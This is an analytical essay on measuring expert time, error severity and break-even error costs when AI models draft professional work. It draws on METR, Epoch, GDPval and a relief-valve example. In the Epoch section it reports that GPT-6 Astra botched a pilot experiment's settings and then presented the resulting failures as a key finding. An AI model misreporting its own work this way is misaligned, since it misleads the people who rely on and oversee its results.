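Changing a single word can correct a serious error in an aircraft manual. Simplified Technical English, a restricted-vocabulary standard used by technical writers in the aerospace industry, reserves the word "caution" for risks to equipment alone. An instruction to keep oxygen tubes clean needs the word "warning" instead, because oxygen and grease can explode and kill someone.

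The same standard also affects what counts as a correction. It allows "check" only as a noun, so a writer has to change "Check that it is safe to supply electrical power" to "Make sure that it is safe to supply electrical power". This change would be a matter of taste in most reports, but in an aircraft manual it is a correction, though probably a minor one, because the original wording breaks a requirement. A firm therefore needs to write down which standards apply before counting starts.

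*Expert in the Loop* (Nieminen, 2025) studied this kind of writing at Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter aircraft, where technical writers turn maintenance engineers' documents into manuals that follow the standard. With the writers' help, Nieminen trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on examples of the work. Experts who compared its output with the original model's preferred the trained version 68 percent of the time, commenting that its text followed the standard better and contained less invented material.

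A preference like this helps in choosing between two models, but it doesn't measure how much post-editing either model's drafts need. The writers could have preferred the better of two drafts that both needed a complete rewrite. To measure the editing, Saab would have to ask writers to edit each draft to publication standard, and then record and grade their changes.

Edit counts can also make a useful draft look bad. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) studied a help desk at DNV, which inspects and certifies ships. GPT-3.5, an older model, drafted answers to ship managers' technical questions using the three most similar cases in an archive of 600,000. The researchers measured how closely each draft resembled the reply the expert sent, assuming that a smaller difference meant a more useful draft. They also pointed out that a draft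 can be a good starting point even when the final reply is very different. The tool showed experts links to the past cases, so an expert might follow a link, find the right precedent and write an answer that used none of the draft's wording.

Even when researchers record both the time and the edits, the reason for the edits can remain unclear. *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. In one study of brain scans, AI assistance cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. When the model drafted the "impression" (the radiologist's concluding summary), editing took longer and the edit distance (a count of the changes between draft and final text) increased.

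Yesil's article attributes the rise in edit distance to mistakes in one passage and to awkward phrasing in another. Edit distance can't show which explanation is right, because either would increase it. The difference matters to a hospital because awkward phrasing wastes a few seconds of a radiologist's time, while an uncorrected mistake in the impression can lead to the wrong treatment.

### Grading by severity

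The remedy is to have a person sort the changes by what would have happened if the draft had gone out as it was. For the relief-valve report, a simple scheme could have two grades of correction and a separate category for style:

| | The draft had it wrong | The draft left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential | A flow rate from a superseded data sheet | The case in which a fire heats the vessel |
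| Minor | A wrong page number in a reference | The date of a drawing |
| Style (not a correction) | A sentence the reviewer finds clumsy | A summary the reviewer likes to have |

The grade depends on how the error affects the decision, so the same error can get different grades. A wrong flow rate is consequential if the correct one calls for a larger valve. It is minor if both rates lead to the same valve size with plenty of margin. The firm may still want to record the source of a minor error, because a superseded data sheet, for example, could cause a harmful error in the next report.

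The firm should report the number of consequential corrections per draft separately rather than combine the grades into one score. If a consequential error counts for ten points and a minor one for one, a draft with ten wrong page numbers scores the same as a draft with an undersized valve, and no choice of weights fully solves this. The firm also needs the separate count to estimate harm, since minor corrections mostly affect time.

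Omissions need their own count because other measures tend to miss them. Retention doesn't measure them, and graders sometimes fail to record them when an answer has several faults. For example, *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from research in theoretical physics, assigns each wrong answer one main label. Conceptual errors take priority, followed by calculation errors, gaps in a derivation, and omissions of a required result or argument. An answer with a wrong sign and a missing result therefore counts as a calculation error.

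Even under that rule, 20 of the 31 errors that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made on tasks that reproduced published research were omissions. Another model, GLM-5.2, made 47 errors, of which 4 were omissions and 29 were calculation errors. These counts show each model's mix of errors, not its error rate. They suggest that a reviewer would want to redo the algebra in GLM-5.2's drafts, but would do better to start reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol's with a list of what the answer should contain.

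### Whether a draft is fit for use

A reviewer can also judge whether the draft as a whole could go out as it is and, if not, how much work it still needs. METR has done this for software. After its first timing experiment, it had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects involved. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that 38 percent of the agent's attempts passed the tests that human programmers had written for the same tasks. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

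Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those four still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. Many of these faults were omissions, so the reviewer would have kept most of the agent's code and written the missing parts. A retention measure would therefore have made the agent's work look better than it was.

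METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission ready, or 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. The original programmers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so fixing even code that had passed the tests would take about a third as long. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its own staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. The estimates also cover only the time to modify the code, not the time to find out what is wrong with it.

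METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 submissions to their projects by AI models, without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code automatically by running tests. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed those tests, even after allowing for disagreement among reviewers.

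The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and METR ranked these reasons by seriousness. Poor code quality was the least serious, followed by damage to other parts of the program and then failure to solve the problem. The share of acceptable code barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successor, Claude Opus 4, but many submissions that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. A manager who tracked only the acceptance rate would have seen little reason to upgrade, even though the faults left for reviewers had become much less serious.

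The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models would probably do better. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. METR presents the result as a warning about reading benchmark scores as usefulness, not as a limit on what the models can do. Even as models improve, reviewers will still have to judge whether work that passes an automated check is fit for use, since a relief-valve calculation can have correct arithmetic but start from the wrong data sheet.

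The research group Epoch AI has applied the same idea to its own work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade models' output by hand against the requirements they would use for a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

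That doesn't mean the models do 65 percent of the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. A count of requirements also needs severity grades, as one error shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who corrected the limit would also have had to discard that conclusion.

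In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models, none of which met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's general index of capabilities, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. An organisation choosing a model to write its drafts should therefore grade some of its own documents before relying on a ranking.

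Epoch's averages also leave out some of the models' successes. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score may stay flat while the models take over more of the work.

### Agreement between reviewers

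Reviewers differ in what they will accept, so a rejected draft is not always a bad one. METR measured this by including in its March study 47 pieces of human-written code that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know this, accepted only 68 percent of them.

METR used the 68 percent acceptance rate for human code as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's code, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 percent. The maintainers also rated how close each piece was to being acceptable, and the human code averaged about 90 percent. So they mostly agreed that the human code was nearly right but disagreed over whether the last details were good enough. The adjustment makes averages fairer, but it doesn't show which individual rejections were reasonable.

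In a large study of chest X-rays that Yesil describes, radiologists accepted 70.5 percent of reports written by AI and 73.3 percent of those written by humans. Most of the rejections of AI reports may therefore have had little to do with AI. The AI reports missed findings in 18.5 percent of cases, against 17.8 percent for the human ones. The exact gap deserves little weight because the review that collected these results did not rate any of its 101 studies as having a low risk of bias, but rejection rates for AI reports still need a human baseline.

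Severity grades need a check on agreement too, but the overall percentage of agreement can be misleading when serious errors are rare. Suppose two engineers separately grade the same 100 changes to relief-valve reports. Each calls ten changes consequential, but only six are the same. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither called consequential, or 92 percent of all the changes. But they agree on only six of the 14 that at least one of them called consequential.

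Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each engineer picked ten changes at random, they would both pick a given change 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both skip it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82 percent, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A firm with a result like this should have the engineers discuss the eight disputed changes and then rewrite the definitions. They may find that one grades an error by the harm it could do in any report and the other by the harm it would do in this one.

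### When the correction is wrong

All these counts depend on the reviewer being right and the draft being wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found several cases of the reverse. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, who supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then attempted the problems with access to the web and ordinary software.

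The researchers at first marked several of Astra's answers as wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If the specialists had been reviewing drafts and had trusted their first solutions, they would have replaced correct results with incorrect ones.

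*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a larger check of this kind. Experts reviewed 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark, on which automatic grading had rejected a model's answer. They attributed 86 of the rejections to faults in the benchmark, four to the grader and only eight to the model. A faulty question doesn't prove that the model's answer was correct, since some questions may have no clear answer. Still, anyone who trusted the answer key would have counted about 90 errors that the model was not shown to have made.

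Relief-valve reports should do better than this, because a reviewer can look up the current data sheet. Humanity's Last Exam also favoured questions that earlier models had got wrong, which tends to select questions with a wrong answer in the key. But engineers do make mistaken corrections, in which they change something right because they believe it is wrong. An engineer who has worked at a plant for years might see an unfamiliar flow rate and change it back to the one they remember, without knowing that the plant had issued a new data sheet in the spring. The review would then have created an escaped error where the draft was correct.

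Mistaken corrections make up a larger share of all corrections as drafts improve. In the running example, 20 percent of drafts contain a consequential error and reviewers find 80 percent of those errors, so they make 16 genuine corrections in 100 reports. If they also make a mistaken correction in 3 percent of the 80 sound drafts, that adds 2.4 mistaken corrections, or about one in eight of all consequential corrections. If a better model lowers the share of faulty drafts to 2 percent and the reviewers' rates stay the same, they make 1.6 genuine corrections and 2.9 mistaken ones, so nearly two thirds of their consequential corrections make the report worse.

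Nobody has measured that 3 percent for relief-valve reports, and a firm can't calculate it from its edit records because they don't show which corrections were mistaken. The firm could instead give a second engineer a sample of the consequential changes, along with the source documents. The engineer would see both versions side by side in random order, without being told which was the draft, and record which is right or that both are acceptable, in which case the change was stylistic. This would be quicker if reviewers noted the source for each consequential correction. Doing so might also prevent some of the mistakes, since the reviewer who remembers the old flow rate would have to open the new data sheet to cite it.

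## Calculating whether assistance pays

Once the relief-valve firm has measured its times and error rates, it can work out how long a report should take when a model drafts it. Every report needs time for specifying the task, waiting and checking. Correcting takes time only if the draft contains a consequential error and the engineer finds it. On average, then:

expected expert time = specifying and waiting + checking + (share of drafts with an error × detection rate × time per correction)

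For the firm, the total is 15 + 75 + (0.20 × 0.80 × 50), or 98 minutes. An unaided report takes 300 minutes, so the model saves 202 minutes, about two thirds of the time. Lijo uses the same formula and assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that a corrected draft is sound. Time spent on minor corrections counts as checking time.

Correcting accounts for only 8 of the 98 minutes, so drafts with fewer errors would barely speed up the work. Even if the model made no errors, the engineer would still spend 90 minutes on each report as long as the firm wanted every draft checked. The work could therefore be at most 300 ÷ 90, or about 3.3, times as fast as before. Lijo compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job a faster machine can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

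A missed error adds no correction time, so by this formula an engineer who spent the full 75 minutes checking and found nothing would look faster, at 90 minutes instead of 98. The firm therefore has to count missed errors separately.

### GDPval's estimates

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. The paper used 220 of these tasks to estimate how much time experts would save by letting a model try first. Unaided experts reported needing 404 minutes on average, and others in the same occupation checked these reports. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes.

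In the simplest workflow, the model tries once, the expert reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough the expert does the whole task by hand. Let H be the unaided time, M the model's running time, R the review time and w the acceptance rate:

expected time with one try = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Patwardhan and colleagues used the model's win rate as the acceptance rate. The win rate is how often blinded expert graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, and it took about 4.5 minutes per task. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

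The expert could also ask for another attempt whenever one fails, and do the task by hand only after n failures:

expected time with up to n tries = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

As n grows, the chance of having to do the task by hand shrinks towards zero, and the expected time approaches (M + R) ÷ w. For GPT-5 that is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as unaided work.

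| Model | Win rate | Speed by running time alone | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Ranking the models by running time would reverse their ranking by how much time they save experts. GPT-4o ran fastest but would have slowed experts down, and an expert who kept asking until it succeeded would have needed more than twice as long as without it. GPT-5 reduces cost slightly more than time (1.18 and 1.63 times cheaper), because review costs 24 percent as much as doing the task unaided and takes 27 percent as long.

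The acceptance rate needed to break even follows from the one-try formula. The expert saves time if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H, which simplifies to

w > (M + R) ÷ H

With GPT-5's running time, the right-hand side is 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28 percent. Getting and reviewing one attempt takes that share of the unaided time, so the model has to succeed on more than about 28 percent of attempts for assistance to save time. The threshold is the same for repeated tries, since (M + R) ÷ w is less than H under the same condition. Each further attempt can be expected to save time if the success rate is above the threshold and lose time if it is below, which is why repeated tries raise GPT-5's figure and lower GPT-4o's.

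Even if experts accepted everything GPT-5 produced, a task would take 113.5 minutes, so they could be at most 3.6 times as fast as before. The speed-up of about 100 times that OpenAI announced is possible only if nobody reviews the work.

### What those estimates assume

Redoing a failed task from scratch is the slowest way to deal with it. If a reviewer could fix every failed draft instantly, the expert would save the maximum amount of time whatever the win rate. Lijo therefore treats GPT-5's one-try result as a range from 1.12 to 3.56 and notes that the published figure is the lowest value in that range.

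Using the win rate as the acceptance rate also lowers the estimate, because work can be worse than an experienced professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade the GPT-5 work that had lost its comparison. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Roughly 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 percent the expert preferred the model's version. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so at most about 18 percent of all its drafts were unfit for use. An acceptance rate of 82 percent in the one-try formula gives a speed-up of 2.2 times. Redefining acceptance this way changes the estimate far more than replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 does.

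Other simplifications make the estimate too high. The formula multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, but models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model succeeds at 60 percent of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds at 18 percent. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 percent, but the expected time for redoing failed tasks rises from 246 to 310 minutes. This brings the total to 424 minutes, which is longer than working unaided. These numbers are invented and rather extreme. An organisation can avoid the problem by calculating separately for short and long tasks.

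The estimate for repeated tries could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the models. Patwardhan and colleagues think it is too pessimistic, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But a task the model has already failed is probably harder than average, so the next attempt may well be less likely to succeed.

The 109 minutes are also a rough stand-in. They come from graders who compared two or more pieces of work, which could take longer than reviewing one draft. But those graders didn't have to sign the result, and someone who does might take longer. The baseline also leaves out the time a supervisor would normally spend reviewing an unaided expert's work, and including it would make the model's assistance compare better.

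Finally, the formulas assume that every draft the expert accepts is sound, even though two GDPval graders judging the same work agreed only 71 percent of the time. The estimates therefore leave out any errors the expert misses.

### Newer models and newer timings

Models have become much better at these tasks since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gives GDPval results for several models. We can put these results into the same formulas if we keep GPT-5's running time and the 109 minutes of review.

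| Model | Wins or ties | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |

Part of the increase from GPT-5's 1.12 comes from scoring, because these percentages include ties and the earlier win rates did not. Counting ties makes sense here, since an expert would presumably accept a draft as good as their own. Newer models may also run for longer, which matters if the expert can't do other work in the meantime. A 23-minute run would then lower GPT-5.5's one-try figure from 2.3 to 2.1.

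Review now takes up most of the expected time, so making it faster would help nearly as much as making the model perfect. Halving review time alone would raise the one-try figure from 2.3 to 3.4, compared with 3.6 if GPT-5.5 succeeded every time.

The formula can't use results for the latest models, because those results compare models with each other rather than with experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted GDPval into a benchmark with Elo ratings. In September, the benchmark placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra's work would win about 44 percent of comparisons with Sol's. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45. Switching to the newest model may not raise an organisation's acceptance rate.

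It would be better to time experts who actually use AI on these tasks, and some such data now exist. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. For comparison, it uses records of experts doing the same 220 GDPval tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window. The recorded times include setting up, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23 percent less time than experts without it, or worked 1.3 times as fast. The 95 percent interval runs from 46 percent less time to 5 percent more.

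The 23 percent seems to cover only the tasks on which GLM 5.2, an open-weight model working alone, had matched the assisted expert's result. For the tasks on which GLM 5.2 had matched the unaided expert, other figures in the paper imply that assistance cut the wage cost of the experts' time by about 48 percent. Both sets of tasks probably favour work that suits models, yet both savings are smaller than the one-try formula predicts for Claude Opus 4.7. This is a reason to be wary of the formula's more optimistic results. Experts in a chat window may also have used the model for parts of a task rather than the whole task.

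Different people did the aided and unaided tasks, as in the British government's comparison of two literature reviews. The interval reflects only the choice of tasks, so it doesn't account for differences between those people. The assisted experts may also have produced better work, since GLM 5.2 matched their results only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts'. However, another AI model did the judging, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 checks. Zeinali and colleagues did not count the errors that remained in either group's work, so their data can't show whether the time saved was worth having.

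### The break-even error cost

A firm that saves time but lets more errors through needs some way of weighing one against the other. If it expresses the cost of an escaped error in expert minutes, it can put both in one sum:

net saving per report = time saved − (extra escaped errors per report × cost of one escaped error)

The break-even error cost is the cost at which the net saving is zero:

break-even error cost = time saved per report ÷ extra escaped errors per report

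In the relief-valve example, 20 percent of drafts contain a consequential error and the engineers miss a fifth of those, so 4 percent of finished reports still contain one, compared with 2 percent when engineers work unaided. Using the model saves 202 minutes per report. Over 100 reports, the firm saves about 337 hours but lets through two extra errors, which is about 168 hours saved per extra error. Using the model is worthwhile only if the harm from each extra error is equivalent to less than 168 hours of an engineer's time, or about a month's work.

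The cost of an error, such as an undersized valve, should cover all its consequences, including replacement, lost production and injuries. Correcting the valve might take a few days if someone notices the problem before installation, but shutting down the plant to replace it could easily cost more than a month of one engineer's time.

Lijo recommends this measure because it doesn't require a researcher to decide what an error is worth. It is adapted from health economics, where a health service divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health gained and compares the result with what it is willing to pay. If the model saves time without adding errors, it is worth using however serious an error is, and the division is unnecessary. If the model slows experts down but prevents errors, it is worth using only when preventing an error is worth more than the time added per error prevented.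 For example, a tool that added 30 minutes to each report and cut escaped errors from 2 percent to 1 percent of reports would be worth using only if preventing an error was worth more than 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours.

Small changes in the error rates move the answer a long way, as different assumptions for the relief-valve firm show:

| Change to the example | Time saved per report | Extra escaped errors per 100 reports | Break-even error cost |
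|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 202 minutes | 2 | 168 hours |
| Checking takes 150 minutes | 127 minutes | 2 | 106 hours |
| Engineers find 70% of errors | 203 minutes | 4 | 85 hours |
| Unaided engineers let errors through in 1% of reports | 202 minutes | 3 | 112 hours |
| Unaided engineers let errors through in 3% of reports | 202 minutes | 1 | 337 hours |
| Engineers also make mistaken corrections in 3% of sound drafts | 201 minutes | 4.4 | 76 hours |

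Doubling the checking time lowers the break-even cost less than a fall in the detection rate from 80 to 70 percent does, though the two are connected because engineers who check for longer tend to find more errors. Mistaken corrections more than halve the break-even cost if each one takes 50 minutes and leaves a consequential error in the report. The unaided error rate also has a large effect, and firms are least likely to know it because few audit the work their engineers did before they started using the model. Distinguishing a 2 percent error rate from a 3 percent one takes a large audit. If a firm has guessed its error rates, its break-even cost is only a rough estimate, however precisely it has timed its engineers.

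A firm that knows how much time it loses to each escaped error can reverse the calculation to find how many extra errors would offset the time saved. If it loses 500 hours, or 30,000 minutes, per error, then saving 202 minutes per report makes up for about 0.7 extra errors per 100 reports. Unaided work already lets through two errors per 100 reports, so the firm can accept 2.7. To stay within that limit, its engineers would have to find about 87 percent of the errors in drafts instead of 80 percent.

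*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar limit for security operations centres, where analysts investigate signs of cyberattacks. The paper also subtracts the price of the technology and the one-off costs of introducing it, such as training. In its simulations, most combinations of models and prices lost money. The exceptions were highly accurate models rented over the internet, with low set-up costs and little uncertainty about performance. The researchers estimated some of the inputs themselves, including the minutes an analyst spends on each alert, though senior practitioners reviewed them.

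Casoria and colleagues include a term for undetected errors, but their simulations set the number of these errors to zero. This assumption matters most for their most favourable result. In the low-uncertainty case, letting the most accurate models work fully autonomously raised the justifiable set-up spending from about 10 percent of operating costs to between 80 and 90 percent. Removing the extra cost of rework raised it only to 20 percent. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from taking people out of the process, where the assumption of no undetected errors is weakest because nobody is there to notice a wrong answer.

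### The consultants and the misleading spreadsheet

Few published studies report both time and error rates, so readers can rarely calculate a break-even error cost from them. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, is an exception. It describes a GPT-4 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, 373 of whom got the task on which the model did badly. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had tested the task beforehand to make sure consultants couldn't solve it simply by pasting it into GPT-4.

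The consultants had good reason to try hard because their results could affect their annual bonuses. Those with GPT-4 still finished sooner and were wrong more often than those without it.

| Compared with consultants without AI | Time saved | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4 | 6.8 minutes | 13.9 | 49 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 11.5 minutes | 24.5 | 47 minutes |

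On this task, GPT-4 was worth using only if somebody could discover and undo a wrong recommendation within about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Unaided consultants needed 38 minutes for the whole task. Lijo, who worked out these figures, doubts that many clients would accept those terms. For the group with the overview, sampling error in the rate of wrong answers alone means the limit could be anywhere from about 33 to 83 minutes. But even 83 minutes of a consultant's time is worth far less than a company would lose by investing in the wrong brand.

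The wrong answers may also have been more expensive than usual. Graders who didn't know the correct answer scored each recommendation out of 10 for how coherent and persuasive it was. The consultants with GPT-4 averaged 6.9, or 7.3 if they had also seen the overview, and those without GPT-4 averaged 5.9. Assisted consultants scored higher even when they were wrong. A client would probably take longer to notice a well-argued mistake, and might spend more money on it before then. The break-even calculation assumes that an escaped error costs the same however it came about, which probably makes assistance look more worthwhile here than it was.

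The 48-minute figure applies only to this task. On the 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, assistance was worthwhile however serious an error would be, because it improved both speed and quality. A consultancy deciding whether to buy the tool would need to know how often each kind of task comes up and whether its consultants can tell the two kinds apart in advance.

### Rare disasters and costs borne by others

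A firm has to compare the break-even error cost with the average cost of an escaped error, which can be almost impossible to learn from experience. Suppose that 99 out of 100 escaped errors in relief-valve reports each take 20 hours to fix, and the hundredth causes a vessel to burst, with losses equal to 100,000 hours of an engineer's time. The average is then about 1,020 hours, six times the firm's break-even cost of 168, so the arrangement loses money.

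The firm would probably conclude the opposite from its own records. With errors escaping in 4 percent of reports, 1,250 reports would contain about 50 escaped errors, and the chance that none of them bursts a vessel is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. A manager who reviewed those reports would most likely find only errors that took up 20 hours each, and would think the model had saved many times more hours than it lost. To avoid this mistake, the firm has to estimate the cost of a disaster from engineering knowledge and from accidents elsewhere in the industry.

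GDPval's estimates of time saved have the same gap, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. Experts judged about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is at most 2 percent of all its drafts. If reviewers miss one in ten of these and unaided experts never make such mistakes, GPT-5's saving of 44 minutes per task disappears once each missed mistake does harm equivalent to more than about 400 hours of work.

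Some harms should not be weighed against time saved. Few people would accept more burst vessels in exchange for saved engineering hours, and a regulator might not allow it. A firm can limit such errors instead of assigning them a monetary value, for example by requiring that reports drafted with a model contain no more undetected errors than unaided ones. The relief-valve engineers would then have to find 90 percent of the errors in drafts, however much time the model saves.

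The average also doesn't show who bears the losses. The firm saves 202 minutes on each report, but the plant's owner and the people who work near the vessel bear most of the harm from an undersized valve. Suppose an escaped error causes a total loss of 1,000 hours and the firm's contract makes it liable for a tenth of that. The firm then loses 100 hours per error, less than the break-even figure of 168, so it still gains an average of 82 minutes per report. When everyone's losses are counted, the average result is a net loss of 998 minutes per report.

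The same thing can happen inside a company. If a drafting department gets credit for the hours it saves and a maintenance department pays for the faulty valves, the drafting department will want to keep using the model long after it has stopped saving the company money overall. Someone whose budget covers both departments should do the calculation. A client who relies on the reports has good reason to ask what the firm assumed an error would cost.

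## Why experts miss errors in drafts

In the running example, engineers check each relief-valve draft for 75 minutes and find 80 percent of the consequential errors. They would find more if they kept going, but each extra minute turns up less than the one before. Lijo describes this with a formula from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy:

detection rate = 1 − exp(−checking time ÷ search time)

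The search time is the average time a reviewer would take to find an error. The formula describes a reviewer who searches steadily without knowing where the error might be, so every minute has the same chance of uncovering an error that is still hidden. A search time of about 47 minutes matches the firm's figures.

| Checking time | Detection rate | Errors found in the last 25 minutes, out of 100 |
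|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 42% | 42 |
| 50 minutes | 66% | 24 |
| 75 minutes | 80% | 14 |
| 100 minutes | 88% | 8 |
| 125 minutes | 93% | 5 |

### How long to check

Lijo assumes that the reviewer wants to keep the total cost as low as possible, counting both their own minutes and the harm from escaped errors. Another minute of checking is then worthwhile if it prevents more than a minute's worth of harm. As the search goes on, the chance that an error is still hidden in the draft falls, until looking further no longer pays. That happens when

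share of reports with an escaped error = search time ÷ (cost of an escaped error − time per correction)

If a missed error wastes just over 20 hours, the right-hand side is about 4 percent, and the firm's 75 minutes of checking is the right amount. If an error wastes 100 hours, the engineers should check for about two and a half hours, which would leave errors in only 0.8 percent of reports. The whole report would then take about 176 minutes, which is still much faster than unaided work and more accurate, provided that the curve holds for such a long search.

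The formula doesn't include the share of drafts that start out faulty. A reviewer who knows that the drafts have improved will reach the same stopping point sooner and let through as many errors as before. For errors that cost just over 20 hours, the model gives these results:

| Drafts with a consequential error | Best checking time | Reports with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 minutes | 4% |
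| 10% | 43 minutes | 4% |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 4% |
| 2% | None | 2% |

Lijo predicts that each halving of the draft error rate cuts checking time by about 32 minutes, but that the finished reports get no better until fewer than 4 percent of drafts are faulty. Below that rate, checking is no longer worth the time it takes, and any further improvement in the drafts directly improves the reports. Lijo has not tested this prediction on people. If it is right, a firm that buys a better model to reduce missed errors may only get faster work.

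### Over-trust and the 25-minute skim

Reviewers can choose the right checking time only if they know how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose an engineer believes 7 percent of relief-valve drafts contain a consequential error, when the true figure is 20 percent. By the same reasoning, this engineer would stop after about 25 minutes and would have found roughly 40 percent of the errors.

| | Careful review | Skim |
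|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 75 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Total expert time per report | 98 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Escaped errors per 100 reports | 4 | 12 |

Skimming saves 54 more minutes per report than careful review but misses eight more errors per 100 reports. It saves time overall only if a missed error adds less than 54 ÷ 0.08 = 675 minutes of work, or about 11 hours. Replacing a valve that the plant has already installed would almost certainly take more work than that.

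Skimming looks better if a manager compares it only with unaided work. It saves 256 minutes per report and adds ten errors per 100 reports, so the two break even when each added error causes a loss of about 43 hours. If the loss is 20 hours, skimming beats unaided work, but careful review beats both.

Lijo gives a general formula for what over-trust costs a reviewer who still does some checking. If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor m, the net loss per draft is

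search time × (m − 1 − ln m)

With a search time of five minutes, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Reviewers who aren't sure how good the drafts are should therefore lean towards distrust. The consultants who were faster and more often wrong with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, although Lijo notes that they could also have judged the risk correctly and thought that little was at stake.

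### When somebody else pays for the error

An engineer who knows the exact error rate may still check too little if missed errors mostly take up other people's time. Suppose a missed error takes up 20 hours in total, only four of them the engineer's. An engineer who considered only those four hours would save the most time by not checking the drafts at all.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. As in Lijo's model, checking has diminishing returns. A worker who finds an error redoes the whole task and may fail at it too.

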